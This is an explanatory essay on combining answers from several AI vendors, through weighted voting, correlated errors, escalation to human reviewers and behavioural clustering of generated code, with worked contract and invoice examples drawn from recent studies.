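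When a question has more possible answers, independent mistakes are less likely to match, so agreement is stronger evidence. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Majority Voting* that with K possible answers, the best weight for a vendor that is right with probability p is ln((K − 1) × p / (1 − p)). With four possible answers, a vendor that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 3.30, and two vendors that are each right 70% of the time have a combined weight of 3.89. The client should therefore follow the weaker pair when they agree and the best vendor otherwise. If mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, this rule is right 92.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the best vendor alone.

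The gain disappears if the two weaker vendors choose the same wrong answer more than about 60% of the times that both err, and the client should then follow the best vendor. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found that models that failed on a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Errors can cluster this way because well-written exam questions have a tempting wrong answer, and many contracts have a tempting wrong reading too.

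### Vendors that decline to answer

Karge proves a jury theorem for agents that may abstain. Each agent first works through practice tasks and learns after each one whether it was right. It keeps a running estimate of its reliability and votes on the final task only if it is confident enough that it is right more than half the time. As the number of agents grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 if the average agent is reliably better than a coin flip and competent agents do not abstain too often.

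In Karge's simulations, half of the agents were right 75% of the time and half 35% of the time. Groups whose agents could abstain did better than groups in which everyone had to vote, because most of the weak agents abstained. When the required level of confidence was very high, even the good agents stopped voting and accuracy fell. The agents err independently in this model, so abstaining doesn't address shared mistakes. They also abstain based on their overall record, not the difficulty of a particular question. A client that tracks its vendors' accuracy could get the same benefit by dropping the worst ones.

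Declining to answer a particular question is a different skill, and current models vary widely in it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on factual questions that it can't answer correctly. It reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

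These differences can distort a vote. Suppose the company hires vendors running on Astra, Carbon and Argon, and asks something that none of them knows. If each guesses at the rate above, independently of the others, the Astra vendor will be the only one to answer about half the time. A client that counts only the votes it receives would accept that lone guess as unanimous. It should require a majority of all the vendors it asked, and count each vendor that declines as a vote to escalate.

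### Nine judges and fifteen models

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) measured how independent the models on a real panel are. Nine models from seven companies read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, Kohli counted the most common answer among 100 people as correct. On the main set of 1,000 sentence pairs, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, five models are worth 1.96 independent votes and nine are worth 2.18, and adding more could not raise the total above about 2.6.

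The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. In a simulation where each judge kept its own error pattern but voted independently, the panel was right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the panel did clearly worse than its best member, scoring 77.7% against 84.2% and 88.7% against 91.2%. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone improved the panel's accuracy on the main set.

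Some of these shared errors may have occurred because the judges read ambiguous sentences the same way, since two thirds of the items came from the ranges where people disagreed moderately or strongly. But the errors still overlapped on the easier items, where at least 80% of people agreed. On those items, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

The Colombian study is a cleaner test for the contract company because legal experts had checked the answers. Manrique and colleagues put 305 multiple-choice questions to fifteen models without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while the majority answer was correct 84.3% of the time. Manrique and colleagues attribute the majority's lower accuracy to correlated errors. These must matter a great deal, since a majority of fifteen models with the same average accuracy but independent errors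 would have been correct about 98% of the time. Unequal accuracy matters too, because the models ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and their votes counted equally. Manrique and colleagues don't report a vote among only the top three or five.

The vote beat eleven of the fifteen models and was almost ten points above their average accuracy of 74.6%. Kohli's panel also beat its average member, by about 4.5 points on the main set. Voting is therefore better on average than choosing a vendor at random, but worse than using the best vendor if the client can identify it.

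Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and they conclude that the group "knows" the answer. The figure is weak evidence for this, because with four options per question, at least one of fifteen models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

The studies disagree about whether using models from different companies helps. Turkmen and colleagues found latent correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 between models from the same company and 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different companies. In Kohli's panel the difference was small, and the most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But that panel contained only two pairs from the same company, so it was a poor test. In the Colombian study, similarly capable models gave similar answers, regardless of who made them. Strong models agree partly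 because they get the same questions right, which does no harm. A client should therefore compare which questions vendors get wrong, not just how often they agree.

### Can better weighting recover the loss?

Kohli tried three alternatives to a simple majority. The Dawid-Skene method estimates each judge's error pattern from how the judges agree with one another, without knowing the right answers. The other two use known answers, one to give accurate judges more weight and the other to give less weight to judges that err together. Dawid-Skene and accuracy weighting recovered at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. On the main set, accuracy weighting raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%, and Dawid-Skene lowered it to 70.7%. Correlation weighting recovered 21% of the gap on one set of questions but did worse than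 a simple majority on another.

Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from about 2.2 effective ones. The formula doesn't support so strong a claim, because the same effective number can go with very different results. In practice, when most vendors make the same mistake, a weighting scheme gets the question right only if it gives the correct minority more weight than the majority, and that requires a way to identify the correct minority.

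A client that knows which vendors tend to make the same mistakes can use this to improve the vote. Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting correlated voters into blocs, settling each bloc's answer and then voting among the blocs. Suppose that five vendors are each right 80% of the time, and three of them run the same base model and always give the same answer. Those three win every majority vote, so the majority is also right only 80% of the time. If the client counts them as a single vote, it has three independent votes and is right 89.6% of the time. An opaque agent's card doesn't show which model the agent runs, but the client could look for vendors that keep making the same unusual mistakes.

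Turkmen and colleagues studied how to choose which models to ask. Their method adds models one at a time, picking whichever contributes the most new information about the right answer. On the medical questions, the best group it found had five models and an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models and about 16.9% for the single best model. Compared with using the best model alone, the client would pay for four extra models to remove roughly one error in thirty.

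Ai and colleagues make the strongest case for better weighting. They use second-order information, meaning how well one model's answers predict another's, which a client can measure without knowing any correct answers. An older rule of this kind picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than the voters' own answers would predict. It works for human crowds that share a bias, but Ai and colleagues show that it does worse than a majority vote in their setting. Their own rule reverses it by comparing the votes each answer got with the votes it would be expected to get if the other models had answered differently. They also use second-order information to estimate each model's accuracy, and then apply the optimal weights.

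With four strong models, the estimated weights beat a majority vote on all three sets of questions, by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. They beat the best single model on two of the three, by about half a point. On MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions, the best single model scored higher, at 91.0% against 90.4%. Improvements were larger with weaker models. On MMLU questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong answer, the weights raised accuracy from 17% to 25%.

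Comparing the vendors' reasoning may find the right answer more often than counting their answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, break each agent's reasoning into steps, find the point where the agents diverge, and have another model decide which branch has better support. The method beat majority voting by about 3.2 points on average across four reasoning benchmarks. On grade-school maths problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it found the right answer 65% of the time. Yang and colleagues tested only small models, and the method needs each agent's reasoning, which an opaque vendor doesn't have to share. A client can ask for a written justification with every answer, but it may have little to do with how the vendor's agent reached the answer.

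Ai and colleagues leave the best single model out of their formal comparison because a client needs correct answers to identify it. That is reasonable if the client has no answers to check against, but the company in the example can test the vendors on old contract questions that its lawyer has already settled. The test has to be large enough to tell the vendors apart. On fifty questions, a vendor that is right 80% of the time will match or beat one that is right 90% of the time about once in ten tries, if their errors are independent. Even with 305 questions, Manrique and colleagues could separate the best model from the rest but not the next three from one another. Vendors that a test can't separate are probably close in accuracy, and a vote has the best chance of beating each vendor when they are close, provided they fail on different questions.

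## What do agreement and disagreement tell the client?

A client can accept the answers on which its vendors agree and escalate the rest, instead of counting votes. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reports that voting withheld doubtful records but did not correct them. That is a poor result if the vote is meant to settle the answer, but it is enough for deciding which records to escalate.

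Some business leaders already use one AI to check another's output. Woollacott (2026) calls this "an accident waiting to happen" in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*. The danger depends on how often the vendors make the same errors.

### Two vendors and a yes-or-no question

Suppose two vendors each answer 90% of a company's yes-or-no contract questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they disagree on the other 18%. The company's lawyer reads those, and the company accepts the 82% on which the vendors agree. One in 82 of the accepted answers, or 1.2%, is wrong, compared with 10% if the company had hired a single vendor and accepted everything.

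Now suppose that the two vendors have an error correlation of 0.5. If each errs with probability q and the correlation is ρ, the chance that both err is:

P(both wrong) = q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

Both vendors are wrong on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of the questions. Each vendor errs on 10% of the questions, so each errs alone on 4.5%, and they disagree on 9%. The company accepts the 91% of answers on which they agree, and about 6% of those are wrong.

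| Error correlation | Questions escalated | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 13.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 6.0% |
| 0.75 | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% |

The correlated pair sends the lawyer half as many questions as the independent pair, but its accepted answers are wrong five times as often. A manager who judges vendors by how rarely they cause a review would pick the correlated pair. Two vendors that rent the same base model and never disagree would score best by that standard.

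A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 among three companies' models on 1,189 yes-or-no questions about real events. All three models read the same search results, which probably raised the figures. Correlations may be lower among vendors that do their own searches.

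The company cannot tell from the disagreement rate alone which situation it is in. Two vendors that are each right 95.3% of the time and make errors independently also disagree on 9% of questions, but only 0.25% of the accepted answers are wrong, not 6%. The company also needs the vendors' error rates, for instance from old questions that its lawyer has settled. On yes-or-no questions, the share that both vendors get wrong is half the difference between the sum of their error rates and the disagreement rate. If each vendor has an error rate of 10% and they disagree on 9% of questions, both are wrong on 5.5%.

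Even if the client doesn't know any of the correct answers, it can use disagreement to work out a minimum error rate. When two vendors give conflicting answers, at least one is wrong, so two vendors that disagree on 18% of questions have an average error rate of at least 9%. Agreement doesn't give a maximum error rate, because both vendors can give the same wrong answer.

When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two models were both wrong on a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% expected by chance. If the correlated pair chooses among four notice periods and picks the same wrong one 70% of the time when both err, the lawyer sees 10.7% of the questions, and 4.3% of the accepted answers are wrong.

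### When to escalate

The company should escalate when

p × L > R

where p is the chance that the answer it would otherwise accept is wrong, given how the vendors voted, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and R is the price of a review. The left side is the expected cost of accepting. The rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer errs with probability e, the gain from a review shrinks and p − e takes the place of p.

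Suppose the lawyer charges €40 to read a clause and a wrong answer costs €1,000 on average. A review is then worthwhile if the chance of error is above 4%. If two equally accurate vendors disagree, either answer is as likely to be wrong as right, so the expected loss is €500 and the lawyer should decide. When the independent pair agrees, the expected loss is €12 and the company should accept the answer. When the correlated pair agrees, the expected loss is €60, so the lawyer should read those clauses too, and the company has gained nothing from hiring the vendors.

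The best response to the same votes depends on how much a wrong answer costs. If it costs only €50, even a disagreement isn't worth €40 of the lawyer's time, and the company can pick either answer. If it costs €5,000, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 0.8%, and it is above that even when independent vendors agree.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, applied a similar rule to content moderation, where a model decides whether a post or video breaks a platform's rules. They trained a small program to predict when the model was right and sent the doubtful cases to people. They put the price of a review at about 64% of the cost of a missed error, so a review should be worthwhile only if the model is more likely than not to be wrong. But their cost formula adds the cost of each missed error and subtracts the same amount for each caught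 one, which counts the loss twice and makes a review look worthwhile at half the proper chance of error. They chose their cut-off by trying many values on labelled cases they had set aside, and a client can do the same with the corrected formula.

### Estimating the chance of error

The company can estimate p by grouping past questions by how the vendors voted and having a person check a random sample of each group. The lawyer reads the disagreements anyway, so those rulings show, with no extra work, which vendor tends to be right. Errors in agreed answers stay hidden unless somebody looks for them, so most of the checking should go to those answers. The lawyer should answer the sampled questions before seeing the vendors' answers, because it is easy to go along with two answers that already match.

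A small sample with no errors is weak evidence that the error rate is low. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) notes that 40 checks without a disagreement are compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. As a rule of thumb, n clean checks rule out error rates above about 3/n. The company would need about 75 clean checks to show that the error rate among agreed answers is below its 4% threshold, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%. If it checks 100 agreed answers and finds six errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%.

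Another AI model did the checking in that study, so *We Fixed the Scorer First* counts the 40 matches as a second model's agreement rather than as verification. Asking a third vendor to check the company's sample would be a mistake for the same reason.

The sample should also separate agreement on yes from agreement on no, because agreement on a rare answer is much weaker evidence. Suppose only 50 of every 1,000 contracts allow an early exit without a fee. If two vendors make errors independently and are each right 90% of the time on both kinds of contract, they will on average both say yes for 40.5 of those 50 and for 9.5 of the 950 that don't allow it. So 19% of the agreed yes answers are wrong, compared with fewer than 0.1% of the agreed no answers. The error rate across all agreed answers is 1.2%, which doesn't show this difference. At a threshold of 4%, the lawyer should read every agreed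 yes and none of the agreed noes.

Each extra group needs its own sample, so a client with few checked cases should use broad groups. The client should also repeat the check from time to time, since a vendor can change its base model without telling anyone.

### How often agreed answers are right

In Kota's study, the majority answer was right 82.9% of the time. It was right 88.3% of the time when all three models agreed and 57.8% of the time when they split two to one, so a split was a strong warning. But the models were unanimous on 978 of the 1,189 questions, and those questions accounted for 114 of the 203 wrong majority answers. A client that sent every split to a perfect reviewer would still have accepted more than half of the errors. When the nine judges in Kohli's study were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, only slightly more often than Kota's three models.

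One of Kota's questions was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. The search returned ten sources listing hosts, none of which mentioned him, and all three models wrongly answered no. A fourth model reading the same ten sources would probably have agreed with them.

The models' stated confidence helped show which unanimous answers were reliable. When the models were unanimous and their average confidence was above the median of 0.91, they were right 97.9% of the time. These cases made up 47% of the questions. Unanimous answers with lower confidence were right only 75.4% of the time. When the models split, confidence made almost no difference. Kota set the cut-off on the same questions he used to measure accuracy, so accuracy will probably be somewhat lower on new ones.

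Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. On the 58 questions where they agreed only afterward, they were right 56.9% of the time, little better than the 52.7% on questions where they never agreed. A client should therefore treat agreement that vendors reach only after seeing each other's reasoning as disagreement.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tested disagreement as a warning sign on a task with higher stakes. Models sorted 300 patients' messages into four levels: self-care, a routine visit, an urgent review by a clinician, and emergency care. Across five pairs of models, the models disagreed on 32% to 43% of the messages, which would go to a person. When they agreed, the label was right only 54% to 60% of the time. A clinic that accepted every agreed label would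 therefore have given the wrong one to between 25% and 30% of all its patients, even after paying people to read the rest of the messages.

Agreement was reliable for self-care, but agreement on an urgent review was right only about a quarter of the time. Only 37 of the 300 messages belonged in the urgent group, so the low accuracy is partly the rare-answer problem again. The models also tended to err on the side of caution. GPT-4o-mini, for example, labeled only 5.3% of the messages too mildly. Zhou and Li suggest that a clinic might accept agreement on self-care, with audits, and have people review everything urgent. The models were small or old, and the two researchers who settled the correct labels were not clinicians, so the percentages don't apply to current vendors, but measuring each label separately is still useful.

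Agreement is even weaker evidence when it comes from one model answering many times. In July, Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this with 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Ding collected 50 answers to each question and compared the share that matched the most common answer with whether that answer was right. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that more agreement always went with more accuracy. It was higher on competition maths, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, than on four-option science questions, which fits the earlier point that matching answers are stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong.

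GPT-4.1, the largest model, gave the most consistent answers, but its consistency was the least useful sign of whether they were correct. On 77% of the science questions, at least 80% of its answers matched, and 48% of those agreed answers were wrong. A smaller model that reasoned step by step had an error rate of 28% at the same level of agreement. A client can't tell from consistency whether a vendor is giving correct answers or repeating the same mistake.

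Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 of the science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with the 27% to 38% expected by chance. All four models missed the same six questions. The sample is small, and Ding calls the comparison exploratory. Some of the shared errors may be due to mistakes in the answer key.

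*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of combining AI answers and found that none was consistently more accurate than asking once, even at 25 times the cost. The study collected 25 answers per question from each of five open models. The methods included majority voting, weighting by confidence and the "surprisingly popular" rule. The questions were yes-or-no and covered facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. On the questions about future events, every method did about as well as guessing.

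They then gave models random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, with no right answer. The models still agreed more often than chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. So some agreement between models comes from shared tendencies in choosing, and two vendors' answers can match even when both models are guessing.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models' stated confidence tracked what other models would say more closely than it tracked the truth, which conflicts with Kota's result. Kota's models had search results, so their confidence may have reflected how clear the evidence was. A client should test the signal on its own tasks before relying on it. The polling study also measured whether combining answers makes them more accurate, but disagreement can serve as a warning even if combining answers doesn't improve accuracy. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like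 Reasoning*, a later version of the work, still describes agreement as useful for deciding which questions need extra checking.

### Does disagreement find the hard questions?

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right, while disagreement is strong evidence that something needs checking. In its tests of models that translate software, the researchers discovered the first wrong translation that had gone unnoticed when they tried another model to save money and got a different result.

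In *CARF* (2026), a model screened about 5,260 scientific articles without seeing how a human reviewer had sorted them, and the two disagreed on 40%. On a separate check, the model flagged 11 of 14 sorting errors that the researchers already knew about. Flagging 40% of articles at random would have caught five or six. This suggests that reviewing the disagreements finds roughly twice as many errors as reviewing the same number of random articles, but still misses some.

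Disagreement between companies' models should be more useful than disagreement within one company's, and the evidence supports this but doesn't settle it. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models label what tutors said in recorded lessons. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.68 to 0.90 when one model was given different expert personalities, and 0.48 to 0.64 between different models with the same personality. In another test, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google labelled 825 statements, and the majority label was less accurate the more the three disagreed. The researchers conclude that disagreement is more informative across companies, but they did not compare how well the two kinds of disagreement predict errors. More disagreement also isn't always better, because a vendor that answered at random would often disagree with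 the others.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, come closer to directly testing whether disagreement signals an error. They ran a second model over the first model's answer and measured how improbable the words were under the second model. The signal's score is how often it is higher for a wrong answer than for a right one, with 0.5 being chance. On a large set of exam questions, this signal scored 0.73, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. Pairs of equal size from different families worked well, so the second model didn't have to be the stronger one. A client could score a vendor's artifact with an open model in this way, without access to the vendor's system. The models tested were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) reports scores of 0.70 to 0.80 on the work of AI agents for a related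 signal, the gap between the ratings of two open models from different families.

A disagreement should go to someone who can settle it, and another model often can't. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) examined 378 cases in which six AI judges disagreed on whether a source supported a claim and a person made the final decision. Single judges matched that decision on factual support in only 43% to 67% of the cases.

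### When the task is ambiguous

Two vendors can disagree without either making a mistake. Suppose a company asks whether it can leave a contract early without paying a fee. Clause 14 lets it leave without a penalty, but the supplier keeps the deposit. A vendor that counts the lost deposit as a fee answers no, and a vendor that doesn't count it answers yes. Both have read the clause correctly, but the question didn't say whether a lost deposit counts as a fee.

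In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled texts from 14 published political science studies and had 13 models label them using the same written instructions. The models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the people, and clearer instructions raised agreement among people and between people and models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much disagreement comes from unclear texts and rules, so a client should not treat every mismatch as a vendor's error.

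The answer format can also cause disagreement. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) covers small models that filled in fields from hospital discharge notes with "yes", "no" or "not documented". Of their disagreements, 98.1% were between "no" and "not documented", and 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". If the client doesn't need to distinguish "no" from "not documented", it can merge them and give its reviewers fewer disagreements to check.

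When two vendors disagree, the company can ask each one what it assumed and which words of the contract it relied on. Bachar and colleagues separate two causes that need different responses. If evidence is missing, such as an appendix that nobody attached, the company should supply it or pass the case to a senior reviewer. If the rule is unclear, a person with authority over the contract should decide what the question means and reword the question. The company then sends the new wording to every vendor, without saying who gave which answer, and compares again. In the example, the new question would be whether the company can leave the contract early without paying or losing any money.

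Having a model rewrite the scoring rules can make AI judges agree more without making them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model find the rules on which five AI judges disagreed most and rewrite them. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but their scores came no closer to the human experts' scores. A model can rewrite an unclear rule so that the judges all read it the same way, but that may not be the reading the client wants.

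He and colleagues tested what happens when people supply that knowledge. Two experts each spent about three hours labelling the tutors' statements that the models had disagreed on and explaining their reasons. A model then rewrote the instructions to match. With the new instructions, the models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% with the instructions the experts had written over six months. The gain was largest for the labels on which the models had disagreed most. The experts already knew the material from those six months, so a newcomer would probably need more than three hours.

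Some questions stay open however much the company clarifies them, because the contract supports two readings and a court could choose either. In that case, the company shouldn't keep asking until the vendors agree. The useful answer is that the clause is open to dispute, and the lawyer can negotiate a clearer one before the company tries to leave the contract.

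## How can code from several agents be compared?

Clients compare programs by running them on the same inputs and checking whether the outputs match. Comparing the text of the code is less reliable, because two correct interest functions can have almost no text in common, while two that differ by a single digit, such as 360 instead of 365 days in a year, return different amounts for every late invoice.

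Comparing programs as text works surprisingly well for short functions from a single model. Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, had Google's Gemini models write 50 versions of each of several hundred short Python functions. In one test they renamed the variables, removed the documentation, grouped identical versions and chose a program from the largest group. The chosen program was right for 91% to 96% of the problems, two or three percentage points below the best method that ran the programs. But a single model tends to write the same solution repeatedly. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs by different models look less alike, so matching text would group few programs from separate vendors.

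### From inputs to clusters

The client first collects inputs, such as old invoices, random values, or unusual cases that a model suggests. The client doesn't need to know the correct outputs, so the method takes little work, but each input must be one that the program is supposed to handle. In programming contests, a model can generate inputs that break the rules of the problem. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a system in which the model also writes several validators, small programs that check an input against the rules. The system keeps an input only if at least 75% of the validators accept it.

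The client then runs every program on every input in a sandbox, an environment without access to the network or the client's files. This protects the client from code it didn't write and stops one program from changing something that another one reads. A time limit, five seconds in Jiang and colleagues' tests, ends programs that would run forever. The client records each program's outputs in order as the program's signature. Programs with equal signatures form a behavioural cluster.

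Suppose four vendors each return an interest function, and the company runs them on five invoices of €10,000 at 8% a year.

| Invoice | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor C | Vendor D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days late in 2027 | €65.75 | €65.75 | €66.67 | €65.75 |
| 30 days late, across 29 February 2028 | €65.75 | €65.75 | €66.67 | €65.75 |
| Paid on the due date | €0.00 | €0.00 | €0.00 | €0.00 |
| Paid 7 days early | €0.00 | €0.00 | €0.00 | error |
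| 365 days late | €800.00 | €800.00 | €811.11 | €800.00 |

A and B have the same signature. C charges more on every late invoice because it divides by 360 days. D stops with an error when the payment date comes before the due date. So there are three clusters. The usual rule is to return any program from the largest cluster, for example the shortest.

Here the largest cluster holds only two of the four programs. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) describes a stricter rule, which returns a program only if the largest cluster contains at least a set share of the programs. If the company sets that share at 75%, it has to escalate.

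Someone who knows the contract can choose among the four programs without reading them. The five invoices reduce the choice to two questions: does the contract use a 360-day or a 365-day year, and what should the function do with an early payment? If the contract uses a 360-day year, the right program is C, which a vote would have discarded.

The result also depends on how the client treats errors. Jiang and colleagues count an error as an output like any other, so D gets a cluster of its own. *CoSPlay* (2026) treats an error as missing evidence, so D joins A and B, which it matches on the other four invoices, and their cluster grows to 75% of the programs. Ignoring errors makes sense if the input may be invalid. But customers sometimes pay early, and a function that crashes on those invoices could stop a payment run, so the company should count the error.

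Another option is to measure how far apart two programs are. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the distance as the share of inputs on which the outputs differ, leaving out inputs that either program can't handle. The distance is 0 between A and B and between A and D, 3/5 between A and C, and 3/4 between C and D. The method splits the programs into two clusters, here A, B and D against C, and returns the most central program of the larger one. Unlike exact matching, it keeps programs together when they differ on one input in a thousand.

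### Differential testing and its descendants

Engineers compared programs to find bugs long before they did so to choose a program. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer maker Digital tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. A computer could generate millions of test programs, but working out the correct result for each by hand would have taken far too long. Using a method McKeeman called differential testing, the testers instead gave each test program to several compilers and looked only at the cases where a compiler crashed, ran forever or gave a different result from the others.

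The method needed good inputs. Random characters rarely got past the first stage of a compiler, so McKeeman's team built generators at seven levels of quality, from random characters up to complete programs that resembled real ones. Even the lower levels exposed bugs, including a compiler crash on the number 1E1000, a 1 followed by a thousand zeros.

Engineers working on N-version programming made similar comparisons in the 1980s, called back-to-back testing. Bishop reports that it found 31 of 33 distinct faults when researchers repeated the reactor project with teams in England, Norway and Finland. On the launch interceptor programs it found 18 of 27, as many as more laborious methods did. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers handled disagreements. In the reactor project they examined all three programs after any discrepancy. In the other experiment a fault counted as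 found only if a majority outvoted the faulty program, so nobody noticed when a correct program was outvoted. A client looking for faults should therefore investigate every disagreement, even when there is a clear majority.

In 2022, researchers began to use the comparison to choose among programs written by AI. DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for a contest problem and grouped them by their outputs. MBR-Exec picked the program whose outputs most often matched those of the others. CodeT had the model write both programs and tests, each test consisting of an input and its expected output. It grouped programs that passed the same tests and scored each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they passed. A group of ten programs that pass four tests scores 40 and beats a group of twelve that pass three, which scores 36. The model also writes the expected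 outputs, so they can be wrong too.

### How much does selection gain?

Jiang and colleagues tested three Gemini models at three levels of reasoning effort on two sets of problems, for a total of 18 combinations. They report that methods like these beat majority voting by 19 to 52 points. This overstates the methods' advantage, because their majority vote threw out every program that failed with an error on any generated input, and it did worse than taking the first program that was valid Python. Compared with taking that first valid program, picking from the largest cluster gained at most 1.8 points and lost as much as 1.9.

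The models already solved more than nine problems in ten, and the largest cluster typically held 38 to 48 of the 50 programs, so the method had little room to improve the results. In the 119 cases where the method chose a wrong program even though at least one of the 50 was right, the largest cluster held only about 26 programs on average. It is therefore reasonable to escalate when the largest cluster is small.

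Selection helps more on harder problems. He and colleagues tested it on programming-contest tasks with 18 programs per task, and it improved on a single program by 0.5 to 13.5 points. GPT-4o mini rose from 41% to 54%, and the stronger GPT-5 nano from 88.5% to 91.2%. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 nano, a single program was right 47.4% of the time, compared with 51.9% when choosing among four, 53.8% among eight and 54.4% among eighteen. Four programs gave almost two thirds of the gain from eighteen, which is encouraging for a client who can afford only a few vendors.

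Both studies drew all the programs for a problem from one model, so their figures may not apply to programs from separate vendors. Those programs should share fewer mistakes, but their quality varies more.

### Inputs that miss the difference

Two programs that behave differently can share a signature if no test input exposes the difference. If they differ on a share d of all inputs, the chance that n random inputs all miss the difference is (1 − d)ⁿ. For example, if 1% of invoices run across 29 February, 50 random invoices will miss a leap-day fault 61% of the time, and finding it with 95% probability takes about 300. A single invoice chosen to run across 29 February would find it.

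In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues with one Gemini model, better test inputs improved accuracy more than the choice of selection rule did. The three rules they compared were right on about 86% of problems when they used only the examples in the problem description, and on about 97% when a model wrote the inputs. The model first listed ten kinds of case, such as "an empty list" or "a sorted list with duplicates", and then wrote five inputs of each kind. Given the same inputs, the three rules never differed by more than 1.4 points. In another test, accuracy rose from 95.1% with five inputs to 97.0% with thirty and then stopped rising.

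He and colleagues generate inputs by fuzzing, without a model. A fuzzer changes inputs at random and keeps those that make the program run code it hasn't run before. Their fuzzer explores one of the candidate programs. A client with programs from four vendors would do better to fuzz each of them, because one program may have separate code for a special case where another has none.

The company's five invoices did not reveal a difference between A and B. At 7.3% a year, the interest on a €1,025 invoice paid one day late is exactly 20.5 cents. Suppose A rounds the half cent up and returns €0.21, while B rounds it down and returns €0.20. They would still have the same signature on all five invoices in the table.

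*CoSPlay* argues that more inputs solve the problem. As the number of inputs grows, matching any particular wrong signature becomes exponentially harder, while all correct programs keep the same signature, so the correct cluster should end up the largest. This holds if the mistakes are unrelated. Programs that make the same mistake match each other on every input, like the coding agents' programs that all computed the wrong circle in Ron and colleagues' experiment.

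### When several outputs are right

Two C compilers can give different results and both be right, because the C standard leaves some results up to the compiler. So when results differed, McKeeman's team generated the test again with a check inside every arithmetic operation, and discarded it if a check showed that the test had broken the rules of the language.

The company can't ignore the difference between €65.75 and €66.67, because the function has to return one of them. The tool in *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) groups the candidate programs by how they behave on inputs where they differ, then gives the user a few answers to choose from. The company's manager would see a question such as "If a €10,000 invoice is 30 days late, should the interest be €65.75 or €66.67?" The manager would need to know the contract to answer it, but wouldn't need to know how to program.

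*BeSpec* (2026) predicts from the written specification how a program should behave, and checks each candidate program against that prediction as well as against the other candidates. This can expose a mistake that all the programs share, unless the model that makes the prediction misinterprets the specification in the same way as the agents did.

Some differences between outputs don't matter. Two functions may list the same overdue invoices in a different order, and a character-by-character comparison would put them in separate clusters. If the order doesn't matter, the client should sort both lists first. Before comparing outputs, He and colleagues also remove differences in line endings and trailing spaces, and ignore warnings from programs that finish successfully. Jiang and colleagues round numbers to six decimal places and record only the type of an error, because the wording of error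 messages can change from run to run.

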